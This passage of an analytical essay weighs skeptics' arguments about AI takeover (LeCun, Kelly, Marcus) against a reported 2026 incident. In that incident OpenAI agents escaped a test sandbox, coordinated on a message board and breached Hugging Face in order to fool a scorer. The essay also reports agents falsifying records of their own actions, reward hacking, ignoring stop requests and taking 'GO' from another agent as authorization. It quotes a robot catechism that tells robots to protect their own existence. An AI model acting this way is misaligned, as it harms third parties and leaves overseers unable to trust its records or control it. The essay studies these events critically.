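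The agents had little reason to attack anyone. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags at once and received full marks.

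At first OpenAI treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains its later conclusion that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four contributing patterns: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. OpenAI also blamed gaps in its own safeguards and called the incident a "warning shot". By late September it had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

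### Whether the agents did what OpenAI asked

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

He has a good case that OpenAI could have prevented this incident. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize what the messages meant. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure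 more than a hundredfold.

Preventing the next incident may be harder. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have reduced the agents' tendency to cheat.

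LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is weaker. OpenAI did ask them to attack software, but it told each one to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents noted in their reasoning that an attack on another company was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and went on looking for a solution. Another had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems and paused until a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorization. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

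Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in tampering with records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive an automated scorer, and none of the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving people. But people use the same records to find out what an agent has done.

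"Asked" could also mean "rewarded in training", and in that sense LeCun may be right. During a training run that contributed to the main model, the model being trained tried more and more often to find hidden files and probe the limits of its tools, and the training reinforced these attempts. OpenAI had also trained agents to work in teams on other tasks. But even if the agents did what their training rewarded, they were pursuing aims that OpenAI did not intend, which is misalignment.

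The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company decided what period they could examine. They could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to get through some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Their subtler findings, such as what motivated the agents, are therefore less certain than their account of the main events, which matches OpenAI's.

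### Two separate reasons for calm

When LeCun blames the sandboxes, he is claiming that the faults of LLMs are ordinary engineering failures that competent people can fix. If he is right, that is reassuring even if LLMs become human-level AI.

LeCun's "off-ramp" claim, that LLMs will never become human-level AI, supports a different argument. If he is right, one might infer that the faults of LLMs are not evidence about the systems that will reach human level. This inference could be correct even if those faults are severe and permanent. LeCun comes close to believing that they are, since he says LLMs are unsafe because of how they work.

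The two reasons are hard to combine. Even if developers have fixed one fault after another in LLMs, that record is encouraging about human-level AI only if experience with LLMs carries over to it. Skeptics who discount LLM misbehaviour because of the off-ramp claim assume that it does not. A skeptic can hold both views, but cannot consistently use the successes with LLMs as evidence about human-level AI while dismissing the failures as irrelevant.

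El Louadi (2025) makes the engineering claim in writing in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He considers four faults of current models (making things up, bias, flattering the user, and alignment difficulties) to be serious but ordinary products of statistics and design. He says that standard techniques have reduced rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude. In his view, flattery is the opposite of what Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals predicts, because it shows too much deference to people. He also says that nobody had observed strategic misalignment.

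El Louadi was writing in November 2025, eight months before hundreds of agents worked together for days to deceive a scorer. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of what Bostrom predicted, that agents with many different goals will seek the same means. It is far less serious than the catastrophes El Louadi doubts, since the agents were pursuing a test score and their plans often failed. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop.

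### Other misbehavior by OpenAI's models

If the faults are ordinary engineering failures, misbehavior should become rarer as developers work on it, even while models grow more capable. OpenAI's experience up to the summer of 2026 partly contradicted this prediction. It found that most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website, but that reward hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable. One agent, told to recreate a software package, used an unknown flaw in its testing interface to copy the original into its submission and received a high reward. Severe forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in.

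Hugging Face was not the only outside party affected. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* describes cases in which agents bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials, or posted material on other organizations' websites that someone then had to clean up. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found, which is mildly reassuring, but its review was still going on in late September. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues cannot settle how common such behavior is or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

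OpenAI's remedies fit the engineering claim better. The company is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions. It also now requires staff to monitor its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the engineering claim is right, later models should cheat less under the same conditions. The hundredfold drop is not yet evidence of this, because OpenAI got it by changing the model's instructions and surrounding software. The same model might not show the drop without those protections.

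### What follows if LLMs are a dead end

Suppose LeCun is right that LLMs will not become human-level AI, and suppose also that nothing about them carries over to the systems that do. Then neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the good behavior of LLMs, which more than a billion people use mostly without trouble, is evidence of how human-level AI will behave.

For example, someone in 2020, before LLMs were much use, might have thought the conditional risk of takeover was 10%. Years of helpful chatbots might then have lowered his estimate to 5%, and the Hugging Face incident might have raised it to 8%. If he now accepts the off-ramp claim and decides that LLMs are irrelevant, he should go back to 10%. To get anywhere near zero, he needs some other argument, such as LeCun's guardrail objectives, which nobody has yet tested in a capable system.

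Some of this misbehaviour would probably also carry over to systems that are not LLMs. Of OpenAI's four patterns, reward hacking is the least tied to LLMs. OpenAI gives the well-known example of an AI that played a boat-racing game about a decade ago. It learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course, because the targets earned points. That system was not an LLM and had not been trained on text. Its developers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, and the makers of a future system could do the same.

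Persistence on impossible tasks could also carry over. In LeCun's design, a system looks for the plan that minimizes a cost function. If its designers penalize failure heavily and forget to make stopping acceptable, the system has a reason to keep trying stranger plans. Unauthorized communication might reappear too, since OpenAI believes it grew out of training agents to work in teams, and developers could train other kinds of AI that way.

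The tendency to adopt goals from other agents looks more like a fault of LLMs. They receive both instructions and information as text, so they can easily mistake one for the other. A system with a fixed cost function would not get a new goal just by reading the word "GO". LeCun's design would probably be less prone to this fault, although a message could still cause its world model to predict the results of its actions incorrectly.

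In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more general reason to expect successors to LLMs to inherit some of their faults. He compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and LLMs from 2017. A system that departs from LLMs can therefore still share older ancestors with them. Alexander expects human-level AI to very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. LeCun's own proposal uses both. Such a system would also have any fault that comes from training large networks that nobody fully understands.

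Alexander writes mainly about timing. He uses Lindy's law to answer people who say that AI needs a new paradigm and conclude that human-level AI is too remote to worry about. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted t years has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting at least s more. The last advance as big as the LLM was nine years ago, so there is an even chance of another within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since the chance of going three more years without one is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. Deep learning is sixteen years old by his count, so there is a 25% chance of an advance that big within about five years.

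These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule uses no information about AI and the next big advance may not be the one that leads to human level. Still, they make it hard to be confident that a new paradigm is decades away. Byrnes had similarly argued in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that ten or twenty years is enough time to invent, refine and scale up a new method.

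### Byrnes accepts the off-ramp claim and worries more

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes writes that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, whatever further training or software developers add to them. He expects a different kind of AI that learns much as a human brain does, and guesses it is probably 5 to 25 years away. These views are close to LeCun's, but Byrnes thinks most AI safety researchers are far too optimistic, including those who put the chance of catastrophe as high as 50%.

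Byrnes is worried partly because he expects the new kind of AI to improve very suddenly. The human brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet it was enough to invent farming, science and rockets, so he infers that a fairly simple learning method has yet to be found. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could then train a human-level system, and that going from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. LeCun's method of trial and error would have little time to work, because there would be few intermediate systems to learn from. Byrnes does not defend these numbers in detail in the essay, and METR's evidence that AI research at Anthropic takes enormous amounts of labor and computing power counts against them, though only for LLMs.

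In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes thinks today's LLMs are mostly as nice as they seem. In his account, an LLM first learns to write what a person would write in the same situation, so it picks up ordinary human decency along with human skills. To show how much comes from imitation, he gives a partly invented example in which a model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training. The chance rises to 0.1% after the model learns to predict text, to 1% after RLHF, and to 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Measured in factors of ten, imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement.

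A brain-like AI would not learn to act by imitation in this way. Byrnes asks what someone with no social instincts would learn from seeing a man called Ahmed wait in line for ice cream. The observer would learn that waiting in line gets people ice cream, but would feel no wish to follow the custom, and would push in front of Ahmed if that worked better. Most people care about fitting in and about how others feel because of innate drives. Developers would have to write something similar into the AI's reward function, and nobody knows how. Byrnes expects that an AI without it would be kind only while kindness served its goals.

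If he is right, the off-ramp claim implies greater danger, because human-level AI will lack the feature that makes LLMs fairly safe. He also complains that researchers trying to replace LLMs often describe their work in safety terms such as "controllability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. LeCun fits this description well, since he promises that his systems will be controllable.

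The same argument implies that LLMs should become less trustworthy as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because their behavior should depend less on imitating people and more on whatever earns a reward. The increase in cheating during OpenAI's training run fits this prediction. Byrnes also cites reports that heavy users find reasoning models more prone to lying and cheating than earlier LLMs, though such impressions are weak evidence. He accepts that developers can reduce the problem by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, but doubts that they can eliminate it.

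Byrnes also assumes that the successor will not imitate people, but its developers might choose to make it do so. They will have LLMs and an enormous amount of human writing, and customers will want a system that behaves in familiar ways. LeCun himself has proposed a chatbot in which an LLM puts the planner's answers into words. A successor that learned its behaviour from human text might be safer than Byrnes fears. But then the behaviour of LLMs would be evidence of how the successor would behave, and so would the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

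## Kevin Kelly on many kinds of AI and the limits of intelligence

Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence has levels, so his case against an AI takeover does not depend on which design of AI reaches human level first. He made the case in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), an essay published in *Wired* in April 2017 and often known by its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. In it, he answers the question he says audiences ask him most, whether AI will become so much smarter than people that humanity goes extinct. He thinks this fear rests on five assumptions that have no evidence, and he offers an alternative to each.

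| Assumption Kelly rejects | His alternative |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can imitate human thinking |
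| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

### Many dimensions of intelligence

Kelly first argues against ranking intelligence on a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, human geniuses higher up and future AI above them. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it can't do most of what people do. AI is uneven in the same way, since a calculator excels only at arithmetic. Kelly expects people to build hundreds of new kinds of mind, all of them strange to us. He had named them two years earlier in the title of *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015).

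The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He pointed out that all five alternatives could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it only has to outperform us. Playing center field in baseball takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because each of them beats him at every skill.

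More generally, suppose minds A and B have scores a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ on n abilities. A is smarter than B without qualification if aᵢ > bᵢ for every i. Kelly is right that many pairs of minds, such as a squirrel and a person, can't be ranked this way, but it doesn't follow that no pair can. One reader objected that we know and can measure the component skills of baseball, but not those of intelligence. That would make it hard to tell when machines had passed us, but it wouldn't prevent them from doing so.

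An AI would not need to be better than people at everything to take over. One that was much better at strategy, persuasion and hacking could be dangerous even if it lacked abilities that some animals have.

Kelly's second alternative is that minds face trade-offs, so one built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Industrial machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a good reason to expect many kinds of AI, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because people would face all the machines together.

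General systems have also done better than he expected. In an interview with nexxworks from about 2024, *We need strategic optimism for building a better future*, he said LLMs were very specific and would only become more so. By August 2026 he thought they had a PhD level of knowledge in "literally every subject", as he wrote in *Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence* on his blog, The Technium.

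Kelly's third alternative concerns what minds are made of. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, including whatever a brain does, but the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. Kelly infers that only something very like brain tissue could think very like a person at a useful speed. He may be right that silicon minds will be alien, but a different material can also make a machine faster than a brain, and an alien mind may be harder to trust. If Byrnes is right that LLMs behave fairly decently because they imitate people, we should want AI to be less alien than Kelly expects.

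### Limits to intelligence, and "thinkism"

Kelly argues that nothing else in the physical universe is infinite, so intelligence probably isn't either, and he asks why the limit couldn't be human intelligence. But a limit is reassuring only if it is close to the human level. The speed of light is finite, yet it is tens of millions of times faster than any sprinter. The human brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 25 watts, limits that don't apply to a data center. Kelly now says nobody knows whether today's LLMs are at 1% or 90% of what is physically possible on their chips.

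He also asked AI experts for evidence that AI was becoming exponentially more intelligent, and they had none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting exponential progress, told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so AI rises through the levels at a steady pace. Kelly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion. But steady progress is enough to reach human level. If each level takes ten times as much effort as the last, and effort grows tenfold every two years, then AI gains a level every two years and will eventually pass any fixed level. Kurzweil saw no conflict between his answer and his own prediction of human-level AI in 2029. At least one measure of output, METR's time horizon, has now grown exponentially.

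Kelly's fifth point is his best. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that a shortage of intelligence is all that holds back progress. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living cells take days or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and a complete simulation would run more slowly than the real cell. Kelly thinks inventing better minds will take trial and error too. Anthropic's estimates fit this fairly well, since research labor there seems to have grown much more than the pace of progress.

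However, Kelly's criticism of thinkism is a better objection to the claim that AI will quickly cure cancer than to the claim that it could gain power. Persuading an official or breaking into a computer doesn't require equipment like a particle collider, and a hacker usually finds out immediately whether an attack has worked. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers within days.

Doing without people would take an AI much longer, since it would need machines to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. In *Robot Basketball*, from September 2026, Kelly describes betting the writer Craig Mod a round of gelato that a team of robots will not beat the best human players by 2040. He says that people use perhaps 400 watts when playing basketball, while a robot needs about 2,000 for strenuous effort, and that robots break when they fall. If robots stay this limited, an AI would have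 a strong reason to keep people alive, though it could still take control of them.

### Whether Kelly changed a date

Kelly does not seem to have published a date for human-level AI, before 2022 or since, but the way he talks about it has changed.

In the nexxworks interview, Kelly called the idea that AI is moving toward generality "an illusion". The interviewer wrote that Kelly considers AGI and superintelligence "romantic science fiction fantasies", which is harsher than any of the Kelly quotes in the interview. Kelly even said that people were already building a planetary superintelligence by connecting the world's computers, though he expected it to be slower or less nimble than a small AI. In a November 2024 memo, which he reposted on The Technium as *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), he wrote that "we have time" because AI needed exponentially more data and computing power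 for modest gains in reasoning, and because organizations would take 5 to 10 years to absorb the AI that already existed.

In 2017 Kelly thought comparing AI with humans made no sense, but he sounded different in 2026. *Three Modes of Cognition*, written that February, divided intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of how the physical world works, and continuous learning. Kelly said AI already greatly exceeded people in the first, had some of the second, and almost entirely lacked the third. He wrote that the three together can make "something like a human intelligence", so he now had a short list of what was missing. Late in 2026, The Technium's *A Proposal for Universal National Service* mentioned in passing that some outdoor and healthcare work will "likely be among the last jobs to be replaced by AI". This assumes that AI will replace many other jobs first.

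Kelly comes closest to giving a date for AGI in one line of *Weekly Links, 07/31/2026*. The post recommends a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec and refers to "his correct prediction 40 years of AGI in 2028". It adds that Moravec was both right and wrong.

Moravec made the prediction in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) explains his method. He estimated how many operations the human retina performs each second and scaled this up to about 10 trillion for the whole brain. He then worked out how much computation a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks using pen and paper, and extended the trend until it reached the brain's level about 40 years later.

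This is a forecast about the price of computing power. It gives a date for human-level AI only if human-level AI requires nothing more than enough computing power. Moravec also gave other dates. In 1995 he said that robots could be as smart as people by 2040, according to Elon University, which keeps an archive of old predictions.

Kelly wrote "correct" before 2028 had arrived, so it is hard to know how much he meant by it. He may expect AGI in about two years, or he may just have been admiring Moravec's curve. A few months earlier, in *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, he had imagined a world in which people still don't know in 2029 whether AGI is possible. He stressed that this was a scenario and not a prediction, but someone who firmly expected AGI in 2028 would probably not have found it so plausible. He has gone from calling AGI a myth to treating it as an open question, but he has not made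 a forecast that can be compared with Chollet's or LeCun's.

### Asteroids, predators and eight billion people

Kelly ended the 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong. He called some kind of AI singularity highly unlikely but not impossible, and compared it to an asteroid strike. He thought we should support the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, but shouldn't base our decisions about climate change or city planning on the risk of a strike. He also agreed with OpenAI that people should work out how to give AI values that match ours.

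Kelly's asteroid comparison assumes that the risk from AI is very small, which is what he needs to prove. Scientists can say that large asteroids are a small risk because they can count craters and search the sky with telescopes. There is no such record for AI. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. If the risk from AI were even 1%, it would be ten thousand times the risk from an asteroid that size, and it should certainly affect policy.

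Kelly used the same comparison in a 2023 interview and also argued that clever people overrate intelligence as a cause of change. A human is far more intelligent than a large predator, but that won't save an unarmed person who meets one. He added that a clever machine would have to overcome the will of eight billion people to survive.

The predator would win that fight, but predators as a group have done badly against people. The thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog, was the top predator in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. The colonists' government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. Thylacines had the will to survive, but people had guns, money and a government, all of which took intelligence to invent, though no colonist had invented them alone. People have also wiped out many animals they never meant to harm, by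 turning the animals' habitat into farms.

Kelly can answer that people, unlike thylacines, would understand what was happening, and that we currently own the guns and the power stations. But a huge population that wants to survive can still lose control of its government to a small group. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service administered some 300 million people. They could do this because they had an army and a great many Indians worked for them as soldiers, police and clerks. This supports Kelly's view that power comes more from organization than from brilliance, but an AI that people already relied on would start with plenty of helpers.

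### A swarm that nobody controls

In *Swarm Intelligence*, published in October 2026, Kelly describes a world 50 years from now that he thinks is more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". Zillions of small AIs run in the background of everything, and people notice them about as much as air. Some are about as smart as an insect, others are mathematical geniuses, and most do one dull job. They check, repair, upgrade and advise one another. No company or government controls the whole system, and when something goes wrong there may be nobody to blame.

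Kelly expects sudden collapse to be a prime danger, because parts of the swarm seize up when they have too many connections and fly apart when they have too few. He also expects scams, parasites and hostile agents, and says the swarm will need something like an immune system. He predicts that it will produce behavior that none of its parts has, which he calls "worrisome and exhilarating". He thinks people will have to manage it as gardeners do, with fences, permissions, isolation and constant intervention, because nobody will understand it well enough to control it directly.

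A swarm would protect people from one kind of takeover, in which a single system gets so far ahead of everything else that nothing can stop it. How much it protects them depends on whether the AIs fail independently. Suppose five AIs monitor a sixth, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous plan. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is also a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the probability is about 5%, and adding more monitors hardly helps.

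Kelly's swarm should do fairly well on this count, because he expects thousands of different species of AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a poor guide to such a swarm, since nearly all of them ran on the same model. But his AIs also rely on one another for verification and trust, and faults can spread that way too. It would help if different people owned them, which is partly why Kelly prefers a billion personal AIs to three or four run by giant companies.

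A swarm might still displace people without any of its members planning to. In a passage that Elon University preserves from the same 1995 interview, Moravec imagined machine minds competing in an ecology of their own, each trying to outsmart the rest and spread its own way of thinking. He didn't expect humanity to last long in that ecology. In his picture, the danger came from competition among AIs, because it rewarded whatever used resources most efficiently.

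Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Many rival firms made the cars, trucks and tractors that replaced them, and none of those firms was trying to get rid of horses. Unlike horses, people vote, own property and write the rules under which the machines compete, but they would have to keep those advantages while handing more and more work to AI.

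Kelly's scenario would make that harder. Once everything from kitchens to planes depends on the swarm, turning it off would do enormous harm, so people can no longer rely on that as the most common answer to the fear of takeover. Gardening works because the gardener can pull up any plant and knows more than the plants do, but some members of Kelly's swarm would know far more than the people trying to contain them.

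### Estimating a risk without a theory

In *Without a theory of intelligence*, from August 2026, Kelly says that nobody knows what intelligence is, how to measure it or why LLMs have it. He compares AI developers to the engineers who built steam engines without a theory of heat, and who wasted decades because they didn't know that an engine's power comes from a difference in temperature. He says AI developers now work by unscientific trial and error. He thinks there is a good chance that alignment will require a theory of intelligence, but allows that no general theory may exist.

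This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's confidence in 2017, when his first alternative was that intelligence has many dimensions. In the new essay he asks whether it has one dimension or many and answers, "We don't know that either." If he is unsure of his premises, he should also be less sure of the conclusions he drew from them.

For example, suppose the conditional risk of takeover is 1% if Kelly's five alternatives are right and imply what he thinks they do, and 20% otherwise. Someone who is 95% confident in them should put the risk at about 2%, while someone who is 70% confident should put it at 6.7%, most of which comes from the chance that Kelly is mistaken. These numbers are invented, but any very low estimate requires great confidence in some argument for it, and Kelly now says that nobody knows enough about intelligence to have that confidence. This lack of knowledge doesn't justify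 a very high estimate either.

Kelly offers a hopeful idea about misalignment in *AIs Want to Be Honest*. He suggests that LLMs tend to be truthful because true statements are consistent with one another and false ones don't fit. His evidence comes largely from conversations with Claude, whose replies described correct answers as feeling more complete. This evidence is weak because a model trained on human writing would probably produce that description whether or not it was accurate. Kelly also says that honesty is not the same as goodness, and gives the example of an honest answer to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

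Some of Kelly's other hopes would make a takeover easier. Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that AI has no survival instinct, but Kelly expects people to give some AIs one deliberately. In *The Emergent Self Loop*, he predicts AIs with "stakes", meaning that they have something to lose from their mistakes and a self to protect. In April 2026 he drafted *A Catechism for Robots*, a set of questions and answers for robots with a lot of autonomy. It tells them to protect their own existence unless that conflicts with helping people and avoiding harm. They should heed people only "to the extent they are doing good", and challenge anyone who intends harm, including harm to the robot. A robot that misjudged its operators' intentions could take this as permission to resist being switched off.

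## Gary Marcus and Michael Jordan on why extinction is unlikely

Gary Marcus and Michael Jordan both reject the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Neither is known for coming to expect human-level AI much sooner, which makes them a useful comparison with Chollet and LeCun. Marcus has made dated forecasts and offered bets on them for years, while Jordan does not seem to have given a date.

### Marcus's dates and bets

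In 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then. The offer grew to $500,000 within days, as Marcus (2022) explained in *Fortune* with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. Musk did not reply to the offer, which had five conditions, including that an AI could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

In a bet like this, Marcus says only when he thinks AGI will not arrive. He said more about when it might in a conversation with the IBM software engineer Grady Booch, apparently from January 2023. Marcus thought AGI would come eventually, "quite possibly before the end of this century". He defined it as a flexible and general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. If it needed seven more discoveries and researchers made one a decade, he said, it would still arrive within 75 years. At one discovery every three years,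 the same calculation gives 21 years.

Marcus also thinks AI could advance quickly once researchers move on from LLMs, which he sees as a detour like biologists' long-held belief that genes were made of protein. Biologists made little progress while they believed this. Less than 40 years after Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, they had discovered its double-helix structure and learned to copy it in the laboratory.

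In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and he writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk did not take that bet either, and his forecast failed.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. These odds are very weak evidence of what Marcus believes, because someone who risks $2,000 to win $20,000 comes out ahead on average unless the chance of losing is above 10/11, or about 91%.

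The list also makes the bet a poor test of when human-level AI arrives. Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new movie, but three require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. AI can fail only two of the ten, so it has to manage at least one of those three. Marcus could therefore win even if AI could do everything most people can.

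His predicted dates for AGI have hardly changed since. According to the description of an undated episode of Keen On America, recorded after his 2024 book, he said that AGI won't come in 2027 or perhaps even by 2050, but will by 2100. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) offered him another million dollars and wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the Brundage tasks.

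That count already looks too low. One of the tasks is to learn almost any new video game within hours. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games are much simpler than commercial ones, so Astra may not pass. Another task is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's models did this in a day for their own proof of the local smoothing conjecture, though the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers.

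Marcus's reason for not changing his view goes back to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only examples that ended in the same digit. The networks could copy new numbers that ended in that digit but failed on numbers that ended in the other, although a child would see the rule. He concluded that neural networks generalize well near their training examples and badly beyond them, so AI also needs symbols and explicit rules. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he says most recent progress came from the harness around the LLM, which he counts as symbolic AI.

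This defends his view of LLMs better than his timeline for AGI. If developers are now adding the ingredient he has urged for decades, they may be making at least one of the discoveries he thought were missing, and he should expect AGI sooner than he did in 2023. He could answer that the results come from narrow fields. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

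Marcus's record against Musk is good, but Musk's forecasts are unusually easy to beat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. Professional-quality forecasters of world events and the public did worst.

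### Coxon's resignation and Marcus's reply

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He explained in a thread on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives are more afraid than they admit in public. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon then told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, though according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he did not think people had to worry yet.

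Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but that does not make them right. Marcus drew the same distinction in his first response, *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026). He disagreed with Coxon "around timing" but called the account of the two companies plausible. He also defended Coxon against invented attacks on his career and politics.

A day later Marcus published his essay on why AI will not kill everyone by 2030. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He says they are not superintelligent yet either, though they presumably will be eventually. Even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, he says, someone would still have to explain how that motive and ability would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain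 this well. He thinks they picture a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work, and that they underrate humanity.

The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Marcus reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*. The physicist Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus took a position between them, advising "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He liked the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how AI would exterminate people weak and meandering. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also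 complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises the book does not fully explain.

In May 2025 Marcus debated the podcaster Liron Shapira over whether the chance of doom was about 50% or under 1%, according to the notes to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Marcus thought extinction was extremely unlikely. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%".

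Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, led Marcus to his 3% estimate. It had been producing antisemitic abuse, and its makers could not bring it under control. Marcus had not changed his mind about when AGI would come, and he thought Grok was a long way from it. He was frightened that a reckless man with enormous power might put a badly controlled AI into robots and weapons all over the world. That disaster does not require human-level AI, so his 3% is not an estimate of the risk conditional on human-level AI.

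In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, a Talking Points Memo piece about the Coxon affair, the journalist Josh Marshall asked where AI researchers get their percentages for extinction. That is a fair question about Marcus's 3% too.

### Losing without knowing how

Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to the demand for a method. A weaker side does not have to foresee how it will lose in order to know that it will. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is d points below the opponent's can expect an average score per game of

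1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)),

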